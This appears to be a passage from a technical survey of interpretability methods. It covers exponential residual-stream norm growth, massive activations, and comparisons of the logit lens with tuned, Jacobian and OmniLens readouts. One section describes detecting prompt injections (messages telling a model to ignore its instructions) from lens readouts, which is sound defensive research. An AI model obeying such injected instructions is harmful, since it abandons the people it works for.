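The best-known measurement comes from a blog post by Heimersheim and Turner (2023), *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. They ran dozens of prompts, most of them written by GPT-4 to resemble GPT-2's training text, through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. They recorded the norm of the residual stream at each layer and token position, except position 0, which holds a marker and behaves differently. The norms of ordinary tokens grew by a nearly constant factor of about 1.045 per layer from layer 5 to layer 41.

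Most of the other models tested, from the GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, also had long stretches of exponential norm growth. In the smallest, distilGPT2 and GPT-2 small, the norm grew faster than exponentially. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the residual stream's coordinates, which is proportional to the norm, rose from about 2 to nearly 16 over twelve layers.

In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm fell instead. Heimersheim and Turner did not expect this and suggested that these models might predict the normalization scale well enough to cancel earlier content. A commenter noticed that all the decreases came in the last two layers and suspected a side effect of EleutherAI's different tokenizer and unembedding. Neither Heimersheim and Turner nor the commenter reported testing these explanations. Whatever the cause, if the last two layers halve the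 norm, they double the DLA of every earlier component.

### Why the vectors get longer

Each attention or MLP block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, so a larger stream norm does not by itself make a block write longer vectors. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations for why later blocks write longer vectors. Later layers might have larger weights, or some property that normalization preserves, such as the number of features in the stream, might increase the length of what blocks write.

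They illustrate the feature explanation with two inputs of length 1, x = ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) and y = ½(−1, 1, 1, 1). One neuron responds to alternating signs and another to a difference between the first and third coordinates. The neurons receive 200 and 0 from x, and 100 and 100 from y. A sigmoid, which maps 0 to 0.5 and large numbers to 1, turns these into (1, 0.5) for x and (1, 1) for y. The output for y is longer, although the inputs have equal length.

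To tell the explanations apart, they looked for growth that did not depend on the real inputs. In the attention layers, the norms of the matrices that turn each head's input into its output grew with depth at about the same rate as the real attention outputs. When they fed the MLPs random vectors of a fixed length, the outputs grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer from layer 30 to layer 43. Both results favor the explanation that later layers have larger weights.

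However, the fit was loose. The heads' combined response to a random vector was five times as long as a real attention output. Random vectors also activated about four times as many MLP neurons as real inputs did, and so produced much longer MLP outputs. No single MLP weight matrix grew at the expected rate. The share of active neurons did rise exponentially, but only between about layers 5 and 20. Heimersheim and Turner conclude that much of the growth comes from the weights, but say they do not fully understand how.

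The direction of the outputs matters as well as their length. When a block adds c to the stream h,

‖h + c‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·c + ‖c‖²

A vector parallel to the stream needs 4.5% of the stream's length to lengthen it by 4.5%, while a perpendicular one needs √(1.045² − 1), or 30%. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs were too short to produce the growth if they were uncorrelated with the stream, so they must point partly along it. DLA and the direct effect disagree on such outputs, at least where the stream keeps roughly the same direction until the end.

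Heimersheim and Turner conjecture that training favors norm growth because it is easier to outweigh old content than to delete it. To delete a vector v, a block has to write exactly −v, but normalization removes the information about v's length from the block's input. Suppose v has length 10 in a stream of length 100 at one token, and length 20 in a stream of length 200 at another. If the two normalized streams are identical, the block writes the same vector at both tokens, so a vector that deletes v completely at the first token removes only half of it at the second. Outweighing v with larger new content doesn't require matching its length.

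*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) supports the premise, noting that a layer can match the residual stream's norm only on average across tokens, so its output will be too large or too small for tokens with unusual norms. This doesn't show that norms grow because growth helps later layers overwrite what is already in the stream.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simpler account. The sum of L independent vectors of length 1 has a length of about √L, so the next layer must write a vector about that long to overwrite it. Training usually penalizes large weights, so according to the paper, the extra length probably comes from the gains γ at the input of each block. Heimersheim and Turner added in an edit that developers often exempt these gains from the penalty. Their weight test could not separate the effect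 of the gains from that of the weights, because they had folded the gains into the weights.

### How growth changes a readout

Growth by a factor of 1.045 per layer multiplies the norm by 1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9 from layer 5 to layer 41. If a component writes a vector at layer 5 and later layers don't change it, its length relative to the stream falls to about a fifth of its initial value by layer 41.

Suppose v has a dot product of 5 with the logit-difference direction for "Mary" over "John", and the normalization scale rises from 2.5 at layer 5 to 12.2 at layer 41. The table gives v's contribution to the logit difference.

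| Readout | At layer 5 | At layer 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale recomputed at each layer | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| Scale of layer 41 frozen | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| No normalization | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If nothing else distinguished the two names, the recomputed lens would show the odds for "Mary" dropping from 7.4:1 to 1.5:1. These odds correctly describe what the model would output if it stopped at each layer, but the drop would not mean that the layers in between wrote evidence for "John".

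The other two readouts keep v's contribution constant, but they distort the distributions of whole states. For example, reading layer 5 with layer 41's scale is equivalent to a temperature of 4.9. Norm growth does not change the token ranking at each layer (ignoring the constant b) or the ratio between two components' DLA values at one position. An early component whose output has a small norm gets a small DLA because it supplies little of the final state, so the small value is not an artifact.

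The factor of one fifth holds only if later layers leave v unchanged, but in practice they may erase it or add more of it. The directions that layers use also drift with depth, which is one reason to fit a separate lens to each layer.

### Newer architectures

In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models of 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, with normalization in different places. In their pre-norm models, the variance of the hidden states rose roughly linearly with depth before training and exponentially afterwards. Variance scales with the square of the norm, so if the norm grows by a factor of 1.045 per layer, the variance grows by a factor of 1.092. The change during training suggests that the exponential growth is learned and that adding up layer outputs isn't enough to produce it.

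The same experiment included models that also normalize each block's output before adding it to the stream, as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 do. In this design, called Peri-LN, each block adds a similar amount of variance, and variance grew almost linearly with depth. If variance is proportional to layer number, a vector written at layer 5 keeps √(5/41), or 35%, of its original relative length by layer 41, compared with 21% under the GPT-2 XL rate. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that in Peri-LN models the magnitude of the hidden states grows at most linearly with depth and their variance at most quadratically. Pre-norm models have no such limit.

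Measurements of released models fit this contrast. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the norm grew by a factor of 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, 4.3 in GPT-2 small, and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analyzed. It also reports per-layer growth factors of 1.326, 1.111 and 1.077, respectively. These are hard to reconcile with the totals, because at 1.111 per layer GPT-2 small would need about 14 layers to reach 4.3, and it has 12. The measurements show that the stream grows, but they don't support extrapolation.

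Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, also describe the growth in pre-norm models as exponential, but in their theory the exponential is an upper bound. In a small Llama-style model, they saw the variance of the deeper layers increase during training, up to 175 in the last layer. Multiplying the output of the normalization at layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ kept it to about 25. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) adds that, at a fixed width, models with more layers have higher variance in the last layer.

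Sun, Song and colleagues attribute the weak contribution of deep layers to this growth, because a block that adds a short vector to a very long one hardly changes the long one. Their rescaled models trained to a lower loss. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied the same rescaling in its training runs and found no improvement in the use of later layers on any of three measures. The growth occurs in both cases, but its role in making deep layers ineffective is disputed.

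Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured much larger models. They ran ten grade-school math problems through Llama 3.1 70B and compared the norm of each layer's output with the norm of the residual stream it was added to. The stream's norm grew quickly, and the outputs' norms grew more slowly. The outputs' size relative to the stream stayed fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and recovered only in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions behaved similarly. In the Qwen 3 models, the relative size of later layers' outputs declined less.

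In Llama, the direction of the layers' outputs changed at the same point. Many layers in the first half wrote vectors that pointed partly against the residual stream, while those in the second half wrote vectors that pointed along it. A late layer can therefore increase the stream's norm with a fairly short output.

It is well established that activation norms grow rapidly with depth in pre-norm models, but not that they grow at a constant rate per layer. Csordás and colleagues did not fit a growth rate, and a constant 4.5% per layer would be a poor guess for a model whose layers change behavior halfway through. An analyst who needs the growth factor has to measure it in the model being studied.

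### The first token and very large coordinates

Within one layer, ordinary tokens have similar norms. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds little variation across seven models and attributes this partly to normalization at layer boundaries. In a pre-norm model, though, that normalization changes only the copy of the activations that each block takes as input. The finding probably doesn't extend to the first token, whose norm is often far larger than those of the other tokens.

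In GPT-2 XL, the norm at position 0 rose steeply in the early layers, levelled off and fell near the end. Heimersheim and Turner suspected that the model could control this norm because position 0 cannot attend to any other token and so always has the same content. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced such norms to a few coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, only dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the 4,096 in the residual stream had very large values, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. These "massive activations" appeared suddenly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

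*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the sudden onset to a single coordinate in the input to one MLP layer. Once that coordinate's value passes a threshold, the layer writes the huge vector.

A single coordinate of this size accounts for nearly all of the state's norm. If the other 4,095 coordinates were all 0.6, a level that only about a tenth of activations exceed, their combined norm would be 38. Adding a coordinate of 2,622 makes the vector about 68 times as long, so normalization shrinks the other coordinates about 68 times more. The logit lens output at this position then depends mostly on the unembedding's weights for one or two dimensions. Since the massive values hardly depend on the text, the lens would give nearly the same distribution there for any prompt.

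This also distorts averages. If nine tokens have a norm of 40 and the first token has a norm of 2,600, the mean is 296, which is far from the norm of any token. With 999 tokens with a norm of 40 instead of nine, the mean is 43, so two analysts could get very different curves from the same model by using prompts of different lengths. Plotting the first token separately, or reporting medians, avoids the problem.

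It is safer to find outlier tokens by their norm than by their position, since dropping position 0 can miss some of them. Besides the first token, Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B can have massive activations at punctuation and at words such as "and" or "of". *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B has none at the first position unless the text begins with the special beginning-of-sequence marker. Without the marker, they appear at the first period instead, so which token is the outlier depends on whether a script adds the marker.

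Older work on compressing models describes a different phenomenon, outlier features, which are dimensions with fairly large values (above 6 in the usual definition) at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 of them in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none coincided with the dimensions of the massive activations. Outlier features occur at many tokens, so removing a few positions does not remove them. If the unembedding gives such a dimension little weight, a large value there acts like a higher temperature. If it gives the dimension a lot of weight, the same few tokens will rank high at many positions.

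### Norm and importance

A model can depend on a long vector even if the vector carries no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Accuracy stayed at 69% when they instead set the activations to their averages over other texts. The model needs these values as constants, apparently because later attention heads attend by default to the tokens where they occur. When the researchers gave a small GPT-2 explicit parameters for this purpose, it trained equally well without massive activations.

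A vector that is small relative to the residual stream can still affect the prediction. Layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B add such vectors, but Csordás and colleagues found that skipping one of these layers changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer. These later layers seem to refine the output distribution. The logit lens supports this interpretation, since its distributions start to approach the final one around the middle of the network, and its top five tokens start to match the final top five. Growing norms can't fully explain this convergence, because they would not change the overlap in top tokens.

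Norm curves show where two conventions will give different numbers and how large the difference will be. They cannot show that a particular attribution is wrong, because the same curve can occur whether or not the component matters. Testing the attribution requires changing the component and comparing the resulting change in the output with the contribution attributed to it.

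## Comparisons of the logit lens with fitted lenses

The logit lens applies weights that the model learned for its last layer to states from earlier layers. A fitted lens first passes each state through a map estimated from the model's own activations, to correct for differences between layers. This map can change which tokens rank highest and, by rescaling the logits, how confident the predictions are. A fitted lens may therefore score better because of either change or both.

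### Failures outside GPT-2

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, introduced the tuned lens, the best-known fitted lens, because the logit lens worked poorly on several models released after GPT-2. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a version by nostalgebraist that runs each state through the model's last layer before the unembedding. This is probably the variant that the 2021 edit to the original post mentions without describing. On the multilingual model BLOOM and Meta's OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

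In these models, the lens ranked the wrong tokens first. A wrong temperature cannot cause these failures, because temperature never changes the order of the tokens.

Belrose and colleagues also measured the bias of a lens, which they define as the KL divergence between the lens distribution and the model's final output distribution, each averaged over all positions in a dataset. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias of the logit lens was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, despite a 75-fold difference in model size.

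"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" concludes that the sequence of logit lens distributions is not a record of beliefs responding to evidence. A rational agent cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, because it would already have adopted the belief it expected to reach. The logit lens underrates the same tokens across layers, so anyone who knew which ones could profit by betting on them at the lens's probabilities.

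That argument holds whatever causes the bias, but the cause can't be determined from the size of the bias. A lens with a high enough temperature would give all 50,257 tokens almost the same probability. Its bias would be about log₂(50,257), or 15.6 bits, minus the entropy of the model's average output. If that entropy were 11 bits, the bias would be about 4.6 bits, even if the lens ranked every token correctly. The input tokens at the top of the BLOOM readouts show that ranking errors occur, but a bias of 4 to 5 bits could come from ranking errors, excessive temperature, or both. A low bias also doesn't make a lens informative, since a lens that ignored the text and always gave the model's average distribution would have a bias of zero.

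### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens makes two corrections to the logit lens. The first adds a learned constant vector b_ℓ in place of the outputs of all later layers, which the logit lens treats as zero. If those outputs are far from zero on average, omitting them gives the final normalization and the unembedding a state unlike those they normally process.

The second correction is a learned matrix A_ℓ, which translates the directions layer ℓ uses into those the last layer uses. To show that these directions differ, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer of Pythia 12B, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the result. Without them, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. Belrose and colleagues measured similarity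 as the cosine between two matrices, which stays the same if every state at one layer doubles in length, so norm growth alone cannot explain the decrease.

The complete formula is

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = W_U · Norm_final(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training keeps the model's normalization and unembedding fixed and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the average KL divergence of the lens distribution from the model's final distribution. Because the target is the model's output rather than the true next token, training doesn't reward the lens for learning information that the model lacks. Training starts from A_ℓ = I and b_ℓ = 0, which is the logit lens, and takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each.

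This objective changes what a lens probability means. Suppose an early state leads to a final probability of 0.9 for "Mary" in half of the texts where it occurs and 0.1 in the other half. The prediction with the lowest average KL divergence is the mean, 0.5. A tuned lens that outputs 0.5 correctly summarizes the information the early state gives about the final output, but the model might not assign "Mary" a probability of 0.5 if it stopped at that layer.

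### How the map can change the temperature

KL training penalizes wrong confidence as well as wrong rankings, but the tuned lens's formula makes it difficult to set the right temperature at every layer. If A_ℓ is a multiple of the identity matrix, a·I, and b_ℓ is zero, the final normalization receives a·h_ℓ and divides out a. A scalar can therefore set the temperature only if it is applied after the final normalization, and the tuned lens has no scalar there.

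The map can still change the temperature by changing how much of the state lies in the unembedding null space. In the two-token model whose third coordinate the unembedding ignores, a bias of (0, 0, 12) turns the state (4, 3, 0) into (4, 3, 12) and so acts like a temperature of 2.6. A matrix that deletes the third coordinate has the opposite effect on the state (4, 3, 12), making all the logits 2.6 times as large. The matrix cannot enlarge them by a greater common factor, because the state then has no null-space component left to remove.

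A tuned lens with a bias reintroduces the dependence on vector length that recomputing the scale had removed. The states (4, 3, 0) and (8, 6, 0) point in the same direction, so the logit lens gives token A a probability of 0.74 in both. With the bias of (0, 0, 12), the probability is 0.60 for the shorter state and 0.66 for the longer one. The readout of a very short state approaches the readout of b_ℓ alone, while b_ℓ hardly affects the readout of a very long state. The learned bias may therefore have almost no effect at a first token whose norm is dozens of times larger than usual.

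### Evidence for the tuned lens

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between separately trained models. In BLOOM 560M, it did better whether or not both lenses included the model's last layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it had much less bias than the logit lens.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct token, so it reflects errors in both ranking and confidence. Suppose a lens assigns probabilities to two tokens, and its top-ranked token is correct 70% of the time. If the top-ranked token always gets a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is 4.0. Dividing the logits by 5.4 lowers that probability to 0.70 and the perplexity to 1.8, without changing which token ranks first.

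Other experiments depend less on confidence. Belrose and colleagues applied the translator (A_ℓ and b_ℓ) fitted for one layer of Pythia 12B to other layers and measured the increase in loss. The increase was small for nearby layers and larger for layers whose covariance matrices were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the increase. Translators transferred worse from layers with the outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the other direction. These results support the idea that A_ℓ corrects for a gradual change in the directions that layers use.

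A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, its KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on conversations the two lenses did not differ significantly.

Fitted maps can exploit correlations that the model does not use, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests. In the first, they searched the states at layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions that most affected the tuned lens. To measure a direction's effect, they replaced each state's value along that direction with the dataset average. They then made the same replacements inside the model and ran the remaining layers. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered for the lens without also mattering for the model.

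The second test checked whether the lens and the model change in the same way. At each layer of Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the ten most influential directions with their values from another text, then computed the cosine between the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's log-probabilities. The cosine was higher at later layers, and at all layers it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Doubling all of a lens's logits doubles its change in log-probabilities but leaves the cosine unchanged, so the test provides good evidence about content but none about temperature.

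The next table lists the main observations and whether a wrong temperature at each layer could produce them without any error in ranking.

| Observation about the logit lens | Could temperature alone produce it? |
|---|---|
| Higher perplexity than the tuned lens | Yes |
| Bias of 4 to 5 bits | Yes |
| Input token ranked first | No |
| Lower causal alignment with the model | No |

Testing a lens with A_ℓ = I, b_ℓ = 0 and one fitted temperature per layer would show how much of the first two differences comes from scale. Belrose and colleagues did not test such a lens, but one of their applications allows a partial answer.

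"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" uses lens readouts from Pythia 12B to detect prompt injections, in this case messages telling the model to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. For tasks with two possible answers, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews in the SST-2 dataset, it records the difference between the answers' log-probabilities at each layer. An outlier detector then looks for unusual sequences of these differences. A wrong temperature at one layer multiplies that layer's difference by a constant. This scaling doesn't affect one of the detectors, the isolation forest, because it splits the data on one feature at a time, at random points within that feature's range.

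On SST-2, this detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.78 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting the logit lens with one temperature per layer could not remove this difference, so for this model and task, the tuned lens must have changed something other than a constant temperature.

### When a lens predicts too well

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) objects that the tuned lens, because it is trained to match the final output, may find the answer before the model has computed it. The paper, from Anthropic, is mainly about concepts that a model holds internally without writing them down, and it tests whether different lenses can find these concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

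One prompt requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". From 38% of the way through the network, the tuned lens showed "red" as its top token. The logit lens showed only word fragments in the first 58% of the network, then "Mars" and later "red" in the upper layers. "Mars" also appeared in some tuned-lens readouts, but at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues think that the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of word the answer will be, then outputs the likeliest word of that kind.

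They also examined the tuned lens's matrix and bias separately. In the first third of the network, the matrix was close to the identity, but the lens's readouts were very different from those of the logit lens. When they removed the bias, the KL divergence between the two lenses fell to nearly zero. The tuned lens's advantage in these layers therefore came almost entirely from the bias, which is the same for every text. They say that the lens is "ignoring the input", which slightly overstates the result, since the lens still adds the state to the bias. But a better score in early layers does not mean that the lens has found an early prediction. The role of temperature also remains open, because the bias can both favor common tokens and change the confidence.

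A control experiment by Belrose and colleagues suggests a similar problem. They read the weight matrices of Pythia 125M through each lens and scored how similar in meaning the top tokens were to one another. For one set of vectors from the attention weights, the logit lens scored 0.116 on the real weights and 0.070 on shuffled weights, while the tuned lens scored 0.167 and 0.116. Shuffled weights scored as high through the tuned lens as real weights did through the logit lens, so the lens itself may account for some of the coherence among top tokens.

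### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose an alternative that is not trained to predict the output. Their Jacobian lens asks how a small change to a state at layer ℓ would change the final state, on average over many texts. For a state at position t, they compute the matrix of derivatives of the final state at t and at every later position t′. They average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

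J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm_final(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. J_ℓ differs from the tuned lens because a derivative measures influence rather than correlation. Suppose a direction in the state always accompanies the output "red", but changing it would not affect the output. The tuned lens can learn to use that direction, whereas the derivative of the output along it is zero. Averaging the derivative over many texts dilutes steps that the model takes only in one context, such as going from "Mars" to "red" when the question is about color.

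The Jacobian lens has no bias vector, so its readout depends on the direction of the state but not its length. Rescaling J_ℓ has no effect on the readout either. The readout's confidence therefore has no calibrated meaning, and most of the paper's analyses use token ranks.

Norms can still affect J_ℓ through the averaging. Each block divides its input by the normalization scale, so the derivative through the block tends to be smaller where the state is longer. Short states can then influence J_ℓ more than long ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that some of the matrices were large enough to distort an average and tried leaving out positions with unusual norms. For Sonnet 4.5, they took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's state because including the last layer sometimes added noise. They suspect that the last layer mainly calibrates the next-token prediction.

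The comparison used six sets of prompts written to require a known intermediate concept, such as "Mars", and measured how highly each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, including the one with multi-step factual questions, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it found almost none of the concepts on the two sets where the next token was only a period or a line break. Differences in temperature cannot explain the result, because the test uses ranks, which temperature does not change.

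The directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to these concepts also had larger causal effects. On the multi-step questions, removing these directions from the model changed its output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions.

The order reverses when the test is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens had the lowest KL divergence from the final output at every depth, while the Jacobian lens had a higher divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues accept this because they did not design the Jacobian lens to anticipate the output. Neither this test nor the recovery of intermediate concepts settles which lens is better in general. The tuned lens is better for finding how early the output becomes predictable, and the Jacobian lens is better for finding intermediate steps.

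### A failed replication and the frequency problem

A self-described beginner in the field compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium, using 60 prompts to measure how highly each lens ranked the model's own top token. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, and the two lenses differed by only one rank at the remaining layer. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens's median rank was never worse than 43.

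This replication is weaker evidence against the Jacobian lens than it appears. It measured agreement with the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found their lens to be the worst on that test. It used GPT-2, the model family on which the logit lens works unusually well. It did not test for intermediate concepts, and its largest model had 355 million parameters. Its Jacobian lens was fitted on only 30 texts, but refitting it on 150 changed little, and in Sonnet 4.5 a Jacobian lens fitted on as few as 10 texts beat both other lenses at finding intermediate concepts. Other researchers have reproduced several of the original results on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 texts.

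A second test in the GPT-2 replication, closer to the lens's purpose, measured how well a readout at layer 9 predicted the tokens one to five positions further ahead. The Jacobian lens scored 8 to 9 nats below the logit lens, and scale may account for part of this gap. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary has an average log-probability of −10.8 nats. For the Jacobian lens to match that, the logit lens would have had to average at least −2.8 nats, or a typical probability of 6%, on tokens up to five positions ahead. That is implausible, so the Jacobian lens probably did worse than a uniform guess by being confident in the wrong tokens. A higher temperature would have reduced its deficit without adding any information.

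The replication found that ranks are also confounded. GPT-2's LayerNorm bias adds the same vector b to the logits at every layer, and across the vocabulary b had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Text consists largely of common tokens, so a lens that always ranks commas, spaces and "the" near the top will often rank the correct token highly. Subtracting b worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still ranked the correct token higher than the Jacobian lens did, but most of its apparent skill at that layer came from b, which does not depend on the text.

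The same problem made the Jacobian lens falsely appear to succeed when the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ. The lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but it did so by predicting filler, with only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts. The entries that were kept belonged mostly to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. Using ranks instead of probabilities removes the effect of temperature, but a lens that ranks tokens purely by frequency can still score well.

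The first few positions of each text, where activation norms are often extreme, also affected the results. Leaving out the first 32 positions when fitting the Jacobian lens improved its typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful benefit from leaving out early positions in Sonnet 4.5, so how sensitive a fitted lens is to unusual norms seems to depend on the model. Testing for this sensitivity requires only a second fit.

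### When the choice of lens changes a conclusion

The tuned lens supports some analyses that the logit lens does not. Earlier research found that middle layers can resist misleading examples in a prompt better than the final layer. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the same pattern in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens is too inaccurate to test for it.

In other cases, the two lenses give different answers. Prediction depth is the layer after which the top token stops changing, and researchers use it to estimate how much computation an example needs. Belrose and colleagues compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B's answer to each example stopped changing. On a task about duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so examples learned late appear to need more layers under the tuned lens but fewer under the logit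 lens. The tuned lens had the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks. Prediction depth depends only on the top token, so temperature does not contribute to this disagreement.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, compare the logit lens with their own method, OmniLens, on GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. On the two smaller models, they also include an ordinary tuned lens, which has a full matrix for each layer. OmniLens takes fewer resources to train because it restricts each matrix to the identity plus a low-rank correction. It also attaches lenses to the inputs and outputs of attention and MLP blocks. None of these lenses isolates a temperature correction.

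On GPT-2, OmniLens's estimate of prediction depth was within one layer of the full tuned lens's on 69–77% of examples, compared with 45% for the logit lens. On the 8B model, the figures fell to 31–38% and 25%. The full tuned lens also placed prediction depth four to five layers earlier than OmniLens did. A claim that a model "decides" at layer 20 may thus depend on which fitted lens the researcher used.

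The choice of lens also affected which attention heads looked important. Pettyjohn and colleagues gave the models 200 toxic prompts, read each head's output through a lens, and counted toxic words among the top 50 tokens. They ranked all heads by this count. The table gives the rank correlation between lenses and how many of their top five heads they share.

| Model | Logit lens and OmniLens | OmniLens and full tuned lens |
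|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73, 4 of 5 | 0.57, 2 of 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.12, 3 of 5 | 0.26, 3 of 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.02, 5 of 5 | not trained |

As models grow, the logit lens and OmniLens agree less on the full ranking of heads, but many of their leading heads are still the same. Pettyjohn and colleagues note that most heads produce few toxic words under any lens, and that these heads dominate a correlation over the whole ranking. The two fitted lenses, OmniLens and the full tuned lens, do not agree much better with each other, and on GPT-2 OmniLens is closer to the logit lens than to the full tuned lens. The correlations therefore do not show that the fitted lenses are right where they differ from the logit lens.

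Vector length may contribute to the disagreement. The logit lens normalizes each head's output separately, so even very short outputs get a full-strength readout, whereas a fitted lens's learned bias can outweigh them. On the 8B model, the logit lens yielded about twice as many toxic words in the second half of the network as in the first, while OmniLens yielded 167 times as many. This difference would be expected if heads in early layers write short vectors. However, the full tuned lens also has a bias, and its ratio was only 2.1. That comparison is imperfect because the full lens was trained on the residual stream, not on head outputs. Comparing each head's count with the norm of its output would test the explanation directly.

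Interventions did not clearly favor one lens. When Pettyjohn and colleagues set the 15 heads that each lens ranked highest in the 8B model to zero, toxicity fell by 16.7% for OmniLens, 7.3% for the logit lens and 0.8% for the full tuned lens. With a milder intervention, which subtracted a toxic direction from the layers containing those heads, the reductions were 17.6%, 17.7% and 23.3%, in the same order. Each figure comes from a single run, and differences of a few points are within the noise.

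The type of component mattered more than the lens. In the 8B model, OmniLens showed the least toxicity in MLP outputs, but subtracting the toxic direction from them reduced toxicity the most. So how strongly a behavior appears through a lens can be a poor guide to where to change it.

Some questions require an intermediate fact that the model fails to recall. Pettyjohn and colleagues repaired such failures by adding the difference between two states to the residual stream, one from a prompt that states the fact and one from a prompt that leaves it implicit. They used each lens to choose the layer for this edit, taking the layer where the lens showed the largest difference in the answer's probability between the two prompts. In the 8B model, this was the last layer for the logit lens. When they added the difference at four times its normal strength, editing the last layer achieved 34% of the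 best possible improvement, compared with 61% for the layer chosen with OmniLens. At normal strength, though, the last layer was the best choice.

Temperature could affect this result because the method compares probabilities across layers. If the logit lens becomes more confident with depth, the same difference in log-odds can produce a larger difference in probability at the last layer. Choosing the layer by the difference in log-odds at a matched temperature would show whether OmniLens's advantage comes from content.

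Some of the tuned lens's advantages shrank or disappeared on other models. Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the prompt-injection experiment, and on the five tasks that had been easiest for the tuned lens, the logit lens scored at least 0.995 on all three models. They suggest that the large gap in the original study was specific to Pythia. On the 70B model, OmniLens kept an advantage on some harder tasks. For example, it scored 0.80 on a set of easy science questions, while the logit lens scored 0.68.

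The causal test gave a similar result. On GPT-2, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.71 for the full tuned lens and 0.40 for the logit lens. On the 8B model, the correlation was between 0.52 and 0.65 for every lens, including the logit lens.

Broad findings can survive a change of lens even when individual rankings do not. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* scores attention heads by projecting their outputs onto the answer's unembedding vector. Most of the high-scoring heads in Gemma-3-27B were in late layers, which could have been an artifact, since direct projection is more accurate near the output. But the high-scoring heads were still concentrated in late layers when the researchers repeated the analysis with a tuned lens. In two other models, they patched activations to measure each head's causal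 effect. The top ten heads by causal effect were also mostly in the upper layers, but only two or three of them were among the top ten by projection.

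## Ablation tests of direct logit attribution

To test a DLA value, researchers ablate the component by replacing its output during the forward pass, then measure how much the final logit changes. The ablated run also passes through the final normalization, so a mismatch between the DLA value and the measured change can come from a change in the normalization scale, as well as from a flaw in the attribution or changes in later layers' outputs.

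### What to put in place of the output

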